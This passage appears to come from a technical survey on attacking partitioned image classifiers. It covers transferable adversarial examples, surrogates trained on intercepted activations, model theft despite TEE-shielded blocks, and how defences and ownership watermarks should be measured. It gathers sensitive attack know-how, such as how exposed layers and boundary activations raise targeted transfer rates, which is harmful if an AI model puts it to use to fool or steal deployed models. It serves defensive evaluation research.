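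The formula also describes only the start of the path. The stronger of their attacks recalculated the gradient 100 times as the picture changed, so the total change may not resemble the initial gradient. To see what happens farther away, Liu and colleagues mapped the models' answers around one picture, along one model's gradient and a random direction. The regions where the five models were correct had similar boundaries and were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. One model's gradient can therefore lead quickly out of another model's correct region even if their gradients at the original photo are almost perpendicular, so a small cosine there is weak evidence that attacks won't transfer.

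### Aiming for a particular wrong label

The nursery needs a targeted attack, which must make the victim give a chosen wrong label, such as "healthy". This is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. With ten labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong label's score in the victim exceeds the correct label's, but a targeted attack needs the chosen label's score to exceed all nine others. The surrogate therefore has to indicate which mistake the victim will make as well as how to cause one.

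In Liu and colleagues' tests, targeted examples made on a single model produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time. When they made the examples on four models together and tested them on a fifth, the rate rose to between 11% and 46%. A change that leads four models to the same wrong label is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. The fifth model misclassified at least 94% of untargeted examples made this way.

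They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the examples made using four models, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture's content, but only 18% received labels close in meaning to the target label. For examples made using a single model, the figures were 57% and 2%.

Targeted transfer is still a research problem in 2026. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents a method for attacking closed models that handle both images and text. Its proof that the method helps covers only a single small step and assumes that the surrogate's gradients already distinguish changes that work well against the victim from those that work less well.

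A high untargeted transfer rate therefore doesn't show that the nursery would get the label it wants from the app. The leaf app's owner is better placed than Liu and colleagues were with a single model, because the surrogate imitates this particular app and shares its outer layers. Experiments would be needed to measure how much that helps in producing a chosen label.

### What intercepted features add

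*Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the leaf app. It studies networks whose first layers run on a small device and whose remaining layers run on a server. The attacker has no weights from either part but intercepts the activation that the device sends to the server. The leaf app's owner has more information than this attacker, namely the exact weights of e and t and the vectors on both sides of the hidden block.

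The victims were three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, VGG16, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2. Rossolini and colleagues divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures in half, training the surrogate on 5,000 and testing the attacks on the rest. The surrogate was always a VGG16 trained from scratch, with small extra layers to give its internal activation the same shape as the intercepted one. Training minimised

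α × (squared difference between the activations) + β × (difference between the outputs)

For comparison, they trained surrogates on the outputs alone, which corresponds to the fully shielded baseline. They then made untargeted adversarial examples that changed each colour value by at most 8/255. On ResNet56, the transfer rate was 61% when the surrogate was trained without the intercepted features and 96% when it was trained with them.

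Training the surrogate on the features helped the attacker more than training it on the victim's outputs. In a related attack, the attacker starts from the surrogate and refines each example with up to 100 queries to the victim. With changes of length at most 1, this attack succeeded on 95.7% of pictures for ResNet56 when the surrogate was trained on the features and the pictures' correct labels, and on 69.6% when it was trained on the victim's full output scores without the features.

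When Rossolini and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes and allowed 25 queries, using the features also reduced the average length of a successful change to ResNet56's inputs from 0.78 to 0.42. By the first-order formula, halving the length needed for the same harm corresponds to doubling the cosine. The formula applies only roughly here, because these attacks also used queries and the averages leave out failures.

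They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, with the models split at three depths. The table gives the transfer rates for changes of at most 8/255.

| Victim | Outputs only | Features after block 1 | Features after block 2 | Features after block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

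Features from later blocks usually helped more, though for ResNet50 the middle split was best. For MobileNetV2, features from the first block gave no real gain at any perturbation size, and with another attack they lowered the transfer rate from 77% to 74%. Early layers often respond to edges and colours that any classifier of such pictures needs, so their activations may reveal little about a particular victim model.

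Matching features can also reduce transfer. In Rossolini and colleagues' study, the attacker doesn't know which layer of the victim produced the intercepted activation, and may train the wrong layer of the surrogate to reproduce it. A moderate mismatch in depth reduced the benefit. When the victim was split late and the surrogate very early, adversarial examples transferred less often than those from surrogates trained on outputs alone. A few early layers probably can't compute what many layers of the victim compute, and training them to match it makes the surrogate worse. The owner of the leaf app avoids this problem because the exposed layers show exactly where the replacement belongs.

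These images were all small, and the surrogates started from random weights. Rossolini and colleagues leave pretrained surrogates and larger datasets to future work.

### Accuracy as a guide to transfer

Rossolini and colleagues report two apparently conflicting findings about task accuracy. Among surrogates split at different depths, those with higher accuracy on unaltered pictures also had higher transfer rates. They therefore suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's split could choose the most accurate surrogate. But when they kept the split fixed and gave feature matching more weight in training, accuracy barely rose while transfer changed much more. Equal weights for features and outputs gave the best transfer overall.

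Both can be true because the two experiments vary different things. A badly chosen split damages the whole surrogate, making it a worse classifier and misaligning its gradients, so accuracy and transfer fall together. With a suitable split, every surrogate is a reasonable classifier, and feature matching mainly affects how it reaches its answers. This can change the gradients around natural images, which transfer depends on, with little effect on the answers at those images, which determine accuracy.

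The three replacements for the linear layer are an extreme case. They all give the correct output on every natural input, so their accuracy is identical, but the one with weights (−5, 10) approximates the original's gradient much less well than the others. An attacker could not work out which one to use by testing them on natural inputs.

Imitating another model may also make a surrogate's loss smoother. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes adjusting surrogates to match another model's outputs. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the adjustment made the surrogates' gradients smaller, especially at adversarial inputs, and adversarial examples made on them transferred better. When the loss is smoother, an attack has fewer weaknesses specific to the surrogate to exploit. The loss can become smoother without any change in accuracy.

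So low accuracy is a reason for an attacker to discard a surrogate, but similar accuracy is no evidence of similar transfer.

### Copies with recovered or exposed weights

If a copy has nearly the same weights as the victim, up to rescaling and reordering, its gradients are also nearly the same, so the cosine between them is close to 1. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on copies of networks with one hidden layer and between 50,000 and 400,000 parameters. They recovered the first-layer weights directly, then corrected the remaining errors by training. Every adversarial example made on the copies fooled the original, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value on handwritten digits and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

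The largest digit copy had a transfer rate of 100%, even though its fidelity was 99.31%, meaning it disagreed with the original on about 70 of 10,000 ordinary test digits. An adversarial example is usually well past the point where the label changes, so it can still transfer despite small errors in the copy. Jagielski and colleagues don't compare these transfer rates with those of copies trained from examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the transfer depended on recovering the weights.

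*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier defence and reports results for copies with only some of the victim's weights. The defence, SEAL, is designed to protect models from someone who taps the connection between a processor and its memory. Encrypting everything slowed the processor considerably, so SEAL encrypts only the weights with the largest absolute values and the activations that would reveal them. The exceptions are the model's first two and last convolutional layers and its final layers, which SEAL encrypts fully.

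One study tested partial weight encryption on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacker had 5,000 pictures and 40,000 artificial variations of them, all labelled by the victim model, and trained replacements for the encrypted weights while leaving the exposed ones unchanged. When all the weights were encrypted, the copies reached about 75% accuracy and a transfer rate of about 20%. Encrypting 40% of the weights in each layer was enough to reduce accuracy to that baseline, but reducing the transfer rate to its baseline took 50%. Below 40%, the transfer rate rose quickly. Encrypting enough weights to remove the attacker's advantage in copying the model's accuracy can therefore still leave some advantage in creating adversarial examples, although the difference here was small.

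These thresholds are probably too optimistic. Transfer sometimes fell below the fully encrypted baseline, and Zuo and colleagues note that the exposed weights, which were the least important ones, may therefore have hindered the copies' training. An attacker could avoid this by retraining those weights or ignoring them. Zhang and colleagues' attacker retrained everything, and most partitions then had to hide over 90% of the computation to match the baseline.

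SEAL's baseline of 20% is also hard to compare with the 61% that Rossolini and colleagues found, because Zuo and colleagues' attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label and made as small a change as possible, both of which reduce transfer. A transfer rate is meaningful only alongside the baseline for the same attack, size of change and data.

### What predicts transfer

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists many proposed predictors of transfer, including similar gradients, smooth losses and simple surrogates. Studies of one predictor, the flatness of the loss around an adversarial example, have produced conflicting results.

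More recent work supports the advantage of simple surrogates, with exceptions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines image classifiers biased toward simpler functions to different degrees. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from the surrogates with the strongest bias transferred best to both victims, but a milder bias reduced transfer in one case.

Studies disagree about how well adversarial examples transfer from robust surrogates, which are trained to resist such examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on robust models transfer more widely than those made on ordinary models, and attributes this to the robust models' reliance on features that many models share. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and finds no consistent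 relationship between robustness and transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. The two results are compatible, because training a surrogate for robustness may improve transfer even if making an already robust surrogate more robust doesn't.

Transfer also depends on how well the surrogate matches the victim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which pixels each system is sensitive to. If a surrogate is sensitive to many pixels that the victim smooths or ignores, much of the perturbation is wasted. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes choosing test surrogates by how closely their internal activations resemble the victim's, and recommends including some with low similarity.

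Similarity inside the network matters most when the attacker changes internal vectors instead of inputs. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on inputs often transfer between models, but attacks on internal representations generally don't unless the two models arrange those representations similarly. Language models fine-tuned from the same starting model do arrange them similarly, so attacks on their internal vectors can transfer. In the leaf app, the surrogate and the victim compute the same h, so a change to h at least means the same thing in both.

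Most of this research compares separately trained models. A model that combines a replacement block with the victim's layers should be more closely aligned with the victim than a separately trained model is, so the published transfer rates may understate the risk to a partitioned model.

### Weakening transfer

A vendor can reduce the harm by making the victim's gradients smaller. In the first-order formula, halving ‖g‖ doubles the change that even an attacker with a perfect copy needs. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger penalties on large weights had this effect, but warn that the model must still do its job well. If the penalty halves both ‖g‖ and the correct label's lead, the attacker needs the same size of change as before.

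Other defences try to reduce the cosine. The pairs of digit classifiers with perpendicular gradients suggest combining models that don't share harmful directions. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) extends this idea to groups of models that differ in architecture, training data and training method, and reports better resistance on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) describes networks trained to mix the classes in their hidden layers. Their gradients no longer lined up with those of other models, although someone who knew a network's weights could still attack it.

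These defences make a victim model unlike models that others have trained independently. A replacement block learns from the victim's activations, so it may learn the victim's unusual directions too. A vendor would have to test such a defence against a surrogate built from those activations before relying on it.

Preventing replacement would not remove the risk either, because an attacker can use the exposed layers alone. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, studied attackers who have only a network's first layers. These attackers could still find universal perturbations, single changes that cause the complete network to make mistakes on many different inputs. In the leaf app, those layers are e, which anyone who owns the phone can read.

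## Which measurements show that a shielded block is protected

Researchers who study partitioned models usually judge a defence by a single comparison. They train a surrogate with everything the design exposes and compare its task accuracy with that of the fully shielded baseline. If the surrogate is no more accurate, they conclude that the hidden part is as safe as if the whole model were hidden.

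This conclusion follows only if three things are true:

- The attacker wants task accuracy.
- No realistic attack would do much better than the one tested.
- The test inputs represent the harm that the vendor fears.

Researchers often leave such premises unstated. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a few stated explicitly what their attacker knows and can do. Some tested a different attacker from the one they defined. Many papers in the field also report too few measures of an attack's success.

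### Accuracy as the measure of theft

Zhou and colleagues state their criterion exactly. An attack succeeds if

A_surrogate ≥ A_victim − δ

where A is task accuracy and δ is the loss of accuracy that counts as tolerable. This suits the attacker they describe, who wants a useful copy and doesn't need the original's exact weights. But they also call the stolen models "high-fidelity", and they don't report fidelity.

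Their attack worked very well against five published ways of disguising weights. Over ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates averaged about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with all the weights in plain form and 62.5% for the fully shielded baseline. These accuracy figures don't establish how often a surrogate gives the same answer as its victim. If a victim is right on 91% of inputs and a surrogate on 90.5%, the two could agree on anywhere from 81.5% to 99.5% of them. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because in the one case they checked in detail, the attack had undone nearly all of the disguise.

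Three other recent defences also rely on accuracy. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects large models that a vendor has customised with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on private data. It ranks the adapters by their effect on model theft and hides only the most sensitive ones. Surrogates then reached about 39% accuracy, matching the fully shielded baseline.

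*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) hides individual tables of weights. The paper warns that a thief could use a surrogate to mislead the vision systems of self-driving cars. The transfer rate would measure that danger, but the two security measures reported are the surrogate's accuracy, at 1.03 times the baseline, and the success of membership inference, at 1.00 times. Accuracy is also used to decide what to hide, with tables added until a simulated thief's surrogate is within about one percentage point of the baseline. The final accuracy score therefore partly checks whether the design met its own target. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough to meet it.

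In *SPOILER*, Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) train the exposed layers to give wrong answers on their own. A small network in the TEE turns their activations into the right answers. Leaving out a term for imitating a teacher, training minimises

(loss of the complete model) − λ × (loss of the exposed layers alone)

so a larger λ makes the exposed layers worse. Kang and colleagues measure security by the surrogate's accuracy alone, and give an average of 0.08 times the baseline. (The accuracies they list work out nearer to 0.11.)

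### Harms that accuracy can miss

Accuracy does say something about fidelity on the same inputs. The bound on the gap between two models' accuracies can be rearranged as

F ≤ 1 − (A_victim − A_surrogate)

A very inaccurate surrogate can't have high fidelity to an accurate victim. If the leaf app is right on 90% of photos and a surrogate on only 30%, the surrogate's fidelity is at most 40%.

This limit is loose when the baseline is high. *SPOILER* reports a fully shielded baseline accuracy of 93.27% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, against 98.63% for the unprotected model. A surrogate with baseline accuracy could have a fidelity of up to 94.6%. Protection equal to hiding everything may also be weak. With a public model and labels for 1% of the training data, a thief could make a copy that many customers would accept, whichever layers were hidden.

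The bound doesn't limit the transfer rate. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark included a surrogate with accuracy near the baseline and a high transfer rate, and in Rossolini and colleagues' tests the transfer rate rose considerably while accuracy barely changed. A vendor who stops hiding weights as soon as the surrogate's accuracy reaches the baseline, as TensorShield does, may stop too early to prevent adversarial examples. This happened in Zuo and colleagues' tests, though by a small margin.

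Protection against membership inference can differ even more from protection against theft. Li and colleagues measured both for a VGG19 classifier on CIFAR-100, with Soter hiding a fifth of the layers. An attacker trying to tell whether a picture was in the training data was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% against the unprotected model and 50% by guessing, so the model was almost completely protected against membership inference. But the surrogate's task accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 71.2% for the unprotected model and 10.5% for the baseline, so the theft had nearly fully succeeded.

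Across their 20 cases, Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest hidden part that reduced each attack to its baseline. When they hid layers starting from the output end, they had to put an average of 21% of the computation in the TEE to achieve this for membership inference and 83% for theft. Accuracy was the stricter test here, but transfer was stricter in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, so a vendor can't assume that passing one test means passing another.

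### Surrogates that do worse than the baseline

An attacker can always ignore the exposed weights, so if an attack scores well below the fully shielded baseline, this shows only that the weights hindered that attack.

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a low score can be misleading. When they simply started training from the disguised weights, the surrogates averaged between 0.63 and 0.66 times the baseline, so all five earlier defences looked better than hiding the whole model. Their new attack raised that figure to 1.45 against the same defences.

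The result for *SPOILER* needs the same correction. Against the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the tested attack produced a surrogate that classified 10% of images correctly, no better than guessing. An attacker who discarded the spoiled layers and started from the public model would reach the baseline of 93.27%. If the spoiled layers contain nothing useful, *SPOILER*'s score should be about 1.00, which is still an excellent result for a design that runs most of the model outside the TEE.

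*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) also makes the exposed model useless by itself, by adding layers that ruin its answers. The TEE holds the keys needed to discard the added layers' results. Surrogates of the protected models averaged 6.99% accuracy over datasets where guessing would average 7%. *Phantom* mentions fidelity as one of a thief's aims but measures only accuracy.

An attacker who had a tenth of the original training data and started from the exposed model reached an average accuracy between 8% and 12%, depending on the settings. A network trained on the same data from random weights averaged 51%, so starting from the exposed model lowered the attacker's accuracy.

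Whether a defence passes also depends on the baseline. Bai and colleagues count a defence as broken if the attacker beats the network trained from random weights. TEESlice failed by this standard because its backbone, trained on the same tenth of the data, averaged between 74% and 79%. But that backbone is a public model, so anyone with the data could get this result without access to the device. Phantom's victims also began as public models, which an attacker could presumably start from as well.

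### The new defence and its untested attackers

Zhou and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the rows and columns of each table of weights before it leaves the TEE. Against their attack, it scored 1.00 times the baseline on average, compared with 1.46 for the best earlier defence. The two defences took about the same time to run.

The average covers nine combinations of model and task, with ratios from 0.78 to 1.31, so attacks that did worse than the baseline cancel out attacks that did better. Since a real attacker could fall back on the baseline, it is fairer to count every ratio below 1 as 1, which raises the average to about 1.06. The highest ratio may be partly an accident. It comes from a task with two possible answers, where the baseline surrogate was right only 51.2% of the time and had learned almost nothing, so even a modest result would give a high ratio.

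A more serious limitation is that they ran their existing attack unchanged, although they had designed the defence to remove the regularities this attack exploits. They claim no universal security, describe the baseline as an empirical reference point and not a guarantee, and leave attacks adapted to the new defence for future work. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about every partition supported only by experiments, since a stronger attacker may appear later.

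The most important attack missing from tests of a shielded block is often the one that trains on boundary activations. In the tests of TensorShield, SPOILER and Phantom, the attackers used exposed weights and the victim's labels, but no recorded activations.

That omission matters less for Phantom and SPOILER. Phantom masks the vectors that pass between the TEE and the GPU. In SPOILER, activations travel only into the TEE, so an observer sees what enters the hidden part but only the final label that leaves it. TensorShield masks only the activations found to reveal the most about membership, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 it masks none. The published test does not show whether its score of 1.03 would hold up against an attacker who trains on the unmasked activations.

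A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because one surrogate that matches the victim proves that the block is exposed, while a hundred poor surrogates show only that those attempts failed.

### Test inputs and the average

Most of these studies score surrogates on each task's standard test data, which resembles the victim's training data. That is appropriate if the vendor fears a rival who sells to the same kind of customer. For other harms, the average score on this data can overstate or understate the block's safety.

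Suppose the leaf app's fully shielded baseline has 45% accuracy, and a surrogate trained on boundary activations also reaches 45%. The baseline surrogate may be right on 45% of every kind of photo, while the one trained on boundary activations is right on 95% of mildew photos and 39.4% of the rest. Both average about 45% if a tenth of the photos show mildew. A rival who sells only to growers worried about mildew would find the second surrogate very useful, but you couldn't tell that from the averages.

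The opposite mistake is also possible. If the vendor's only paying customers are vineyards, a fidelity of 97% on garden photos may exaggerate the commercial threat. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by naming the kinds of input that matter, collecting a test set for each, and reporting a separate figure for each set.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A vendor who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. If the copy runs on a rival's server, the vendor can't compare weights and has to compare the models' answers instead. Ownership tests use unusual inputs because two good models will agree on most ordinary ones even if neither is a copy of the other.

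A watermark is a response that the vendor deliberately trains into the model. For example, the vendor could add 100 leaf photos with a small blue square in one corner to the training data, all labelled "rust". These photos are the triggers. An unrelated model is unlikely to label them "rust", so if a suspected copy does, that is evidence that it was copied.

The copy doesn't have to reproduce the watermark perfectly. If an unrelated model calls each trigger "rust" with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the probability that it does so for at least 30 of the 100 is about 1 in 40 million. A surrogate with only 30% fidelity on the triggers would therefore be strong evidence of copying. (Triggers that all contain the same square aren't really independent, so a careful vendor would also test unrelated models.)

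But a replacement block may not learn even that much. No gardener's photo has a blue square in the corner, so passive collection never records the trigger, and any neurons that only the square activates stay inactive throughout the record. The surrogate could then match the app on nearly every garden photo and still pass for an independent model. It would keep the parts of the response that depend on e and t, because it contains exact copies of those layers.

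*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, by Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), addresses this weakness. Its training method makes the hidden activations for triggers and ordinary inputs more similar, so that the same neurons process both. A thief who copies the model's ordinary behaviour then tends to copy the watermark too. On image and speech tasks, fewer than 100 queries to a stolen copy were enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, and the watermark reduced the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

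A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The vendor instead searches for mistakes that the model already makes and that copies inherit. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) look for adversarial examples that make copies give a chosen wrong label but don't affect independently trained models. They score each candidate by

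(share of copies it fools) × (1 − share of independent models it fools)

An input that fools 90% of copies and 80% of independent models scores only 0.18, because it exploits a weakness that most models share. An input that fools 90% of copies and 10% of independent models scores 0.81. In the main tests, these fingerprints separated copies from independent models perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model) of 1.0. Earlier fingerprints reached 0.63.

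These results concern copies of whole models, so a vendor would have to repeat the tests with replacement blocks. Fingerprints have one advantage in those tests because they use the model's mistakes on inputs close to natural ones, where the recorded activations constrain the replacement most. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) later tested recent watermarking schemes against a wide range of removal attacks and found that none was robust in practice.

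A block that doesn't respond to a watermark's trigger may still be a copy. A watermark that survives copying may help the vendor in court, but it doesn't make the surrogate less useful to the thief.

### Matching the measurement to the harm

Later layers may magnify an activation error or almost erase it, so the size of the error matters in itself only to someone who wants the block's output vectors for another purpose, such as using the block in a different network.

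For each harm in the table, the vendor should try the strongest available attack, including one that trains on any readable boundary activations, and count the baseline as one of the attacker's options.

| Harm feared | Measurement that bears on it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A rival sells a working copy to similar customers | Task accuracy on natural inputs | The victim's accuracy and the fully shielded baseline |
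| A copy replaces the original in systems that rely on its exact answers, including its mistakes | Fidelity on natural inputs | Agreement between the victim and separately trained models |
| A copy works in a new market or on rare, serious cases | Fidelity on named shifted sets, with one figure for each, plus task accuracy where correct labels exist | The baseline surrogate on the same sets |
| A copy escapes an ownership test | Fidelity on the triggers or fingerprint inputs | Independent models on the same inputs |
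| An attacker uses a copy to fool the original | Transfer rate, reported separately for any wrong label and for a chosen one | The baseline surrogate, with the same attack and size of change |
| An attacker learns whose data the vendor trained on | Success rate of membership inference | Guessing and the fully shielded baseline |
| A rival builds the hidden block into another network | Activation error on the vectors that the other network would send to the block | The error of a block that always outputs zeros |
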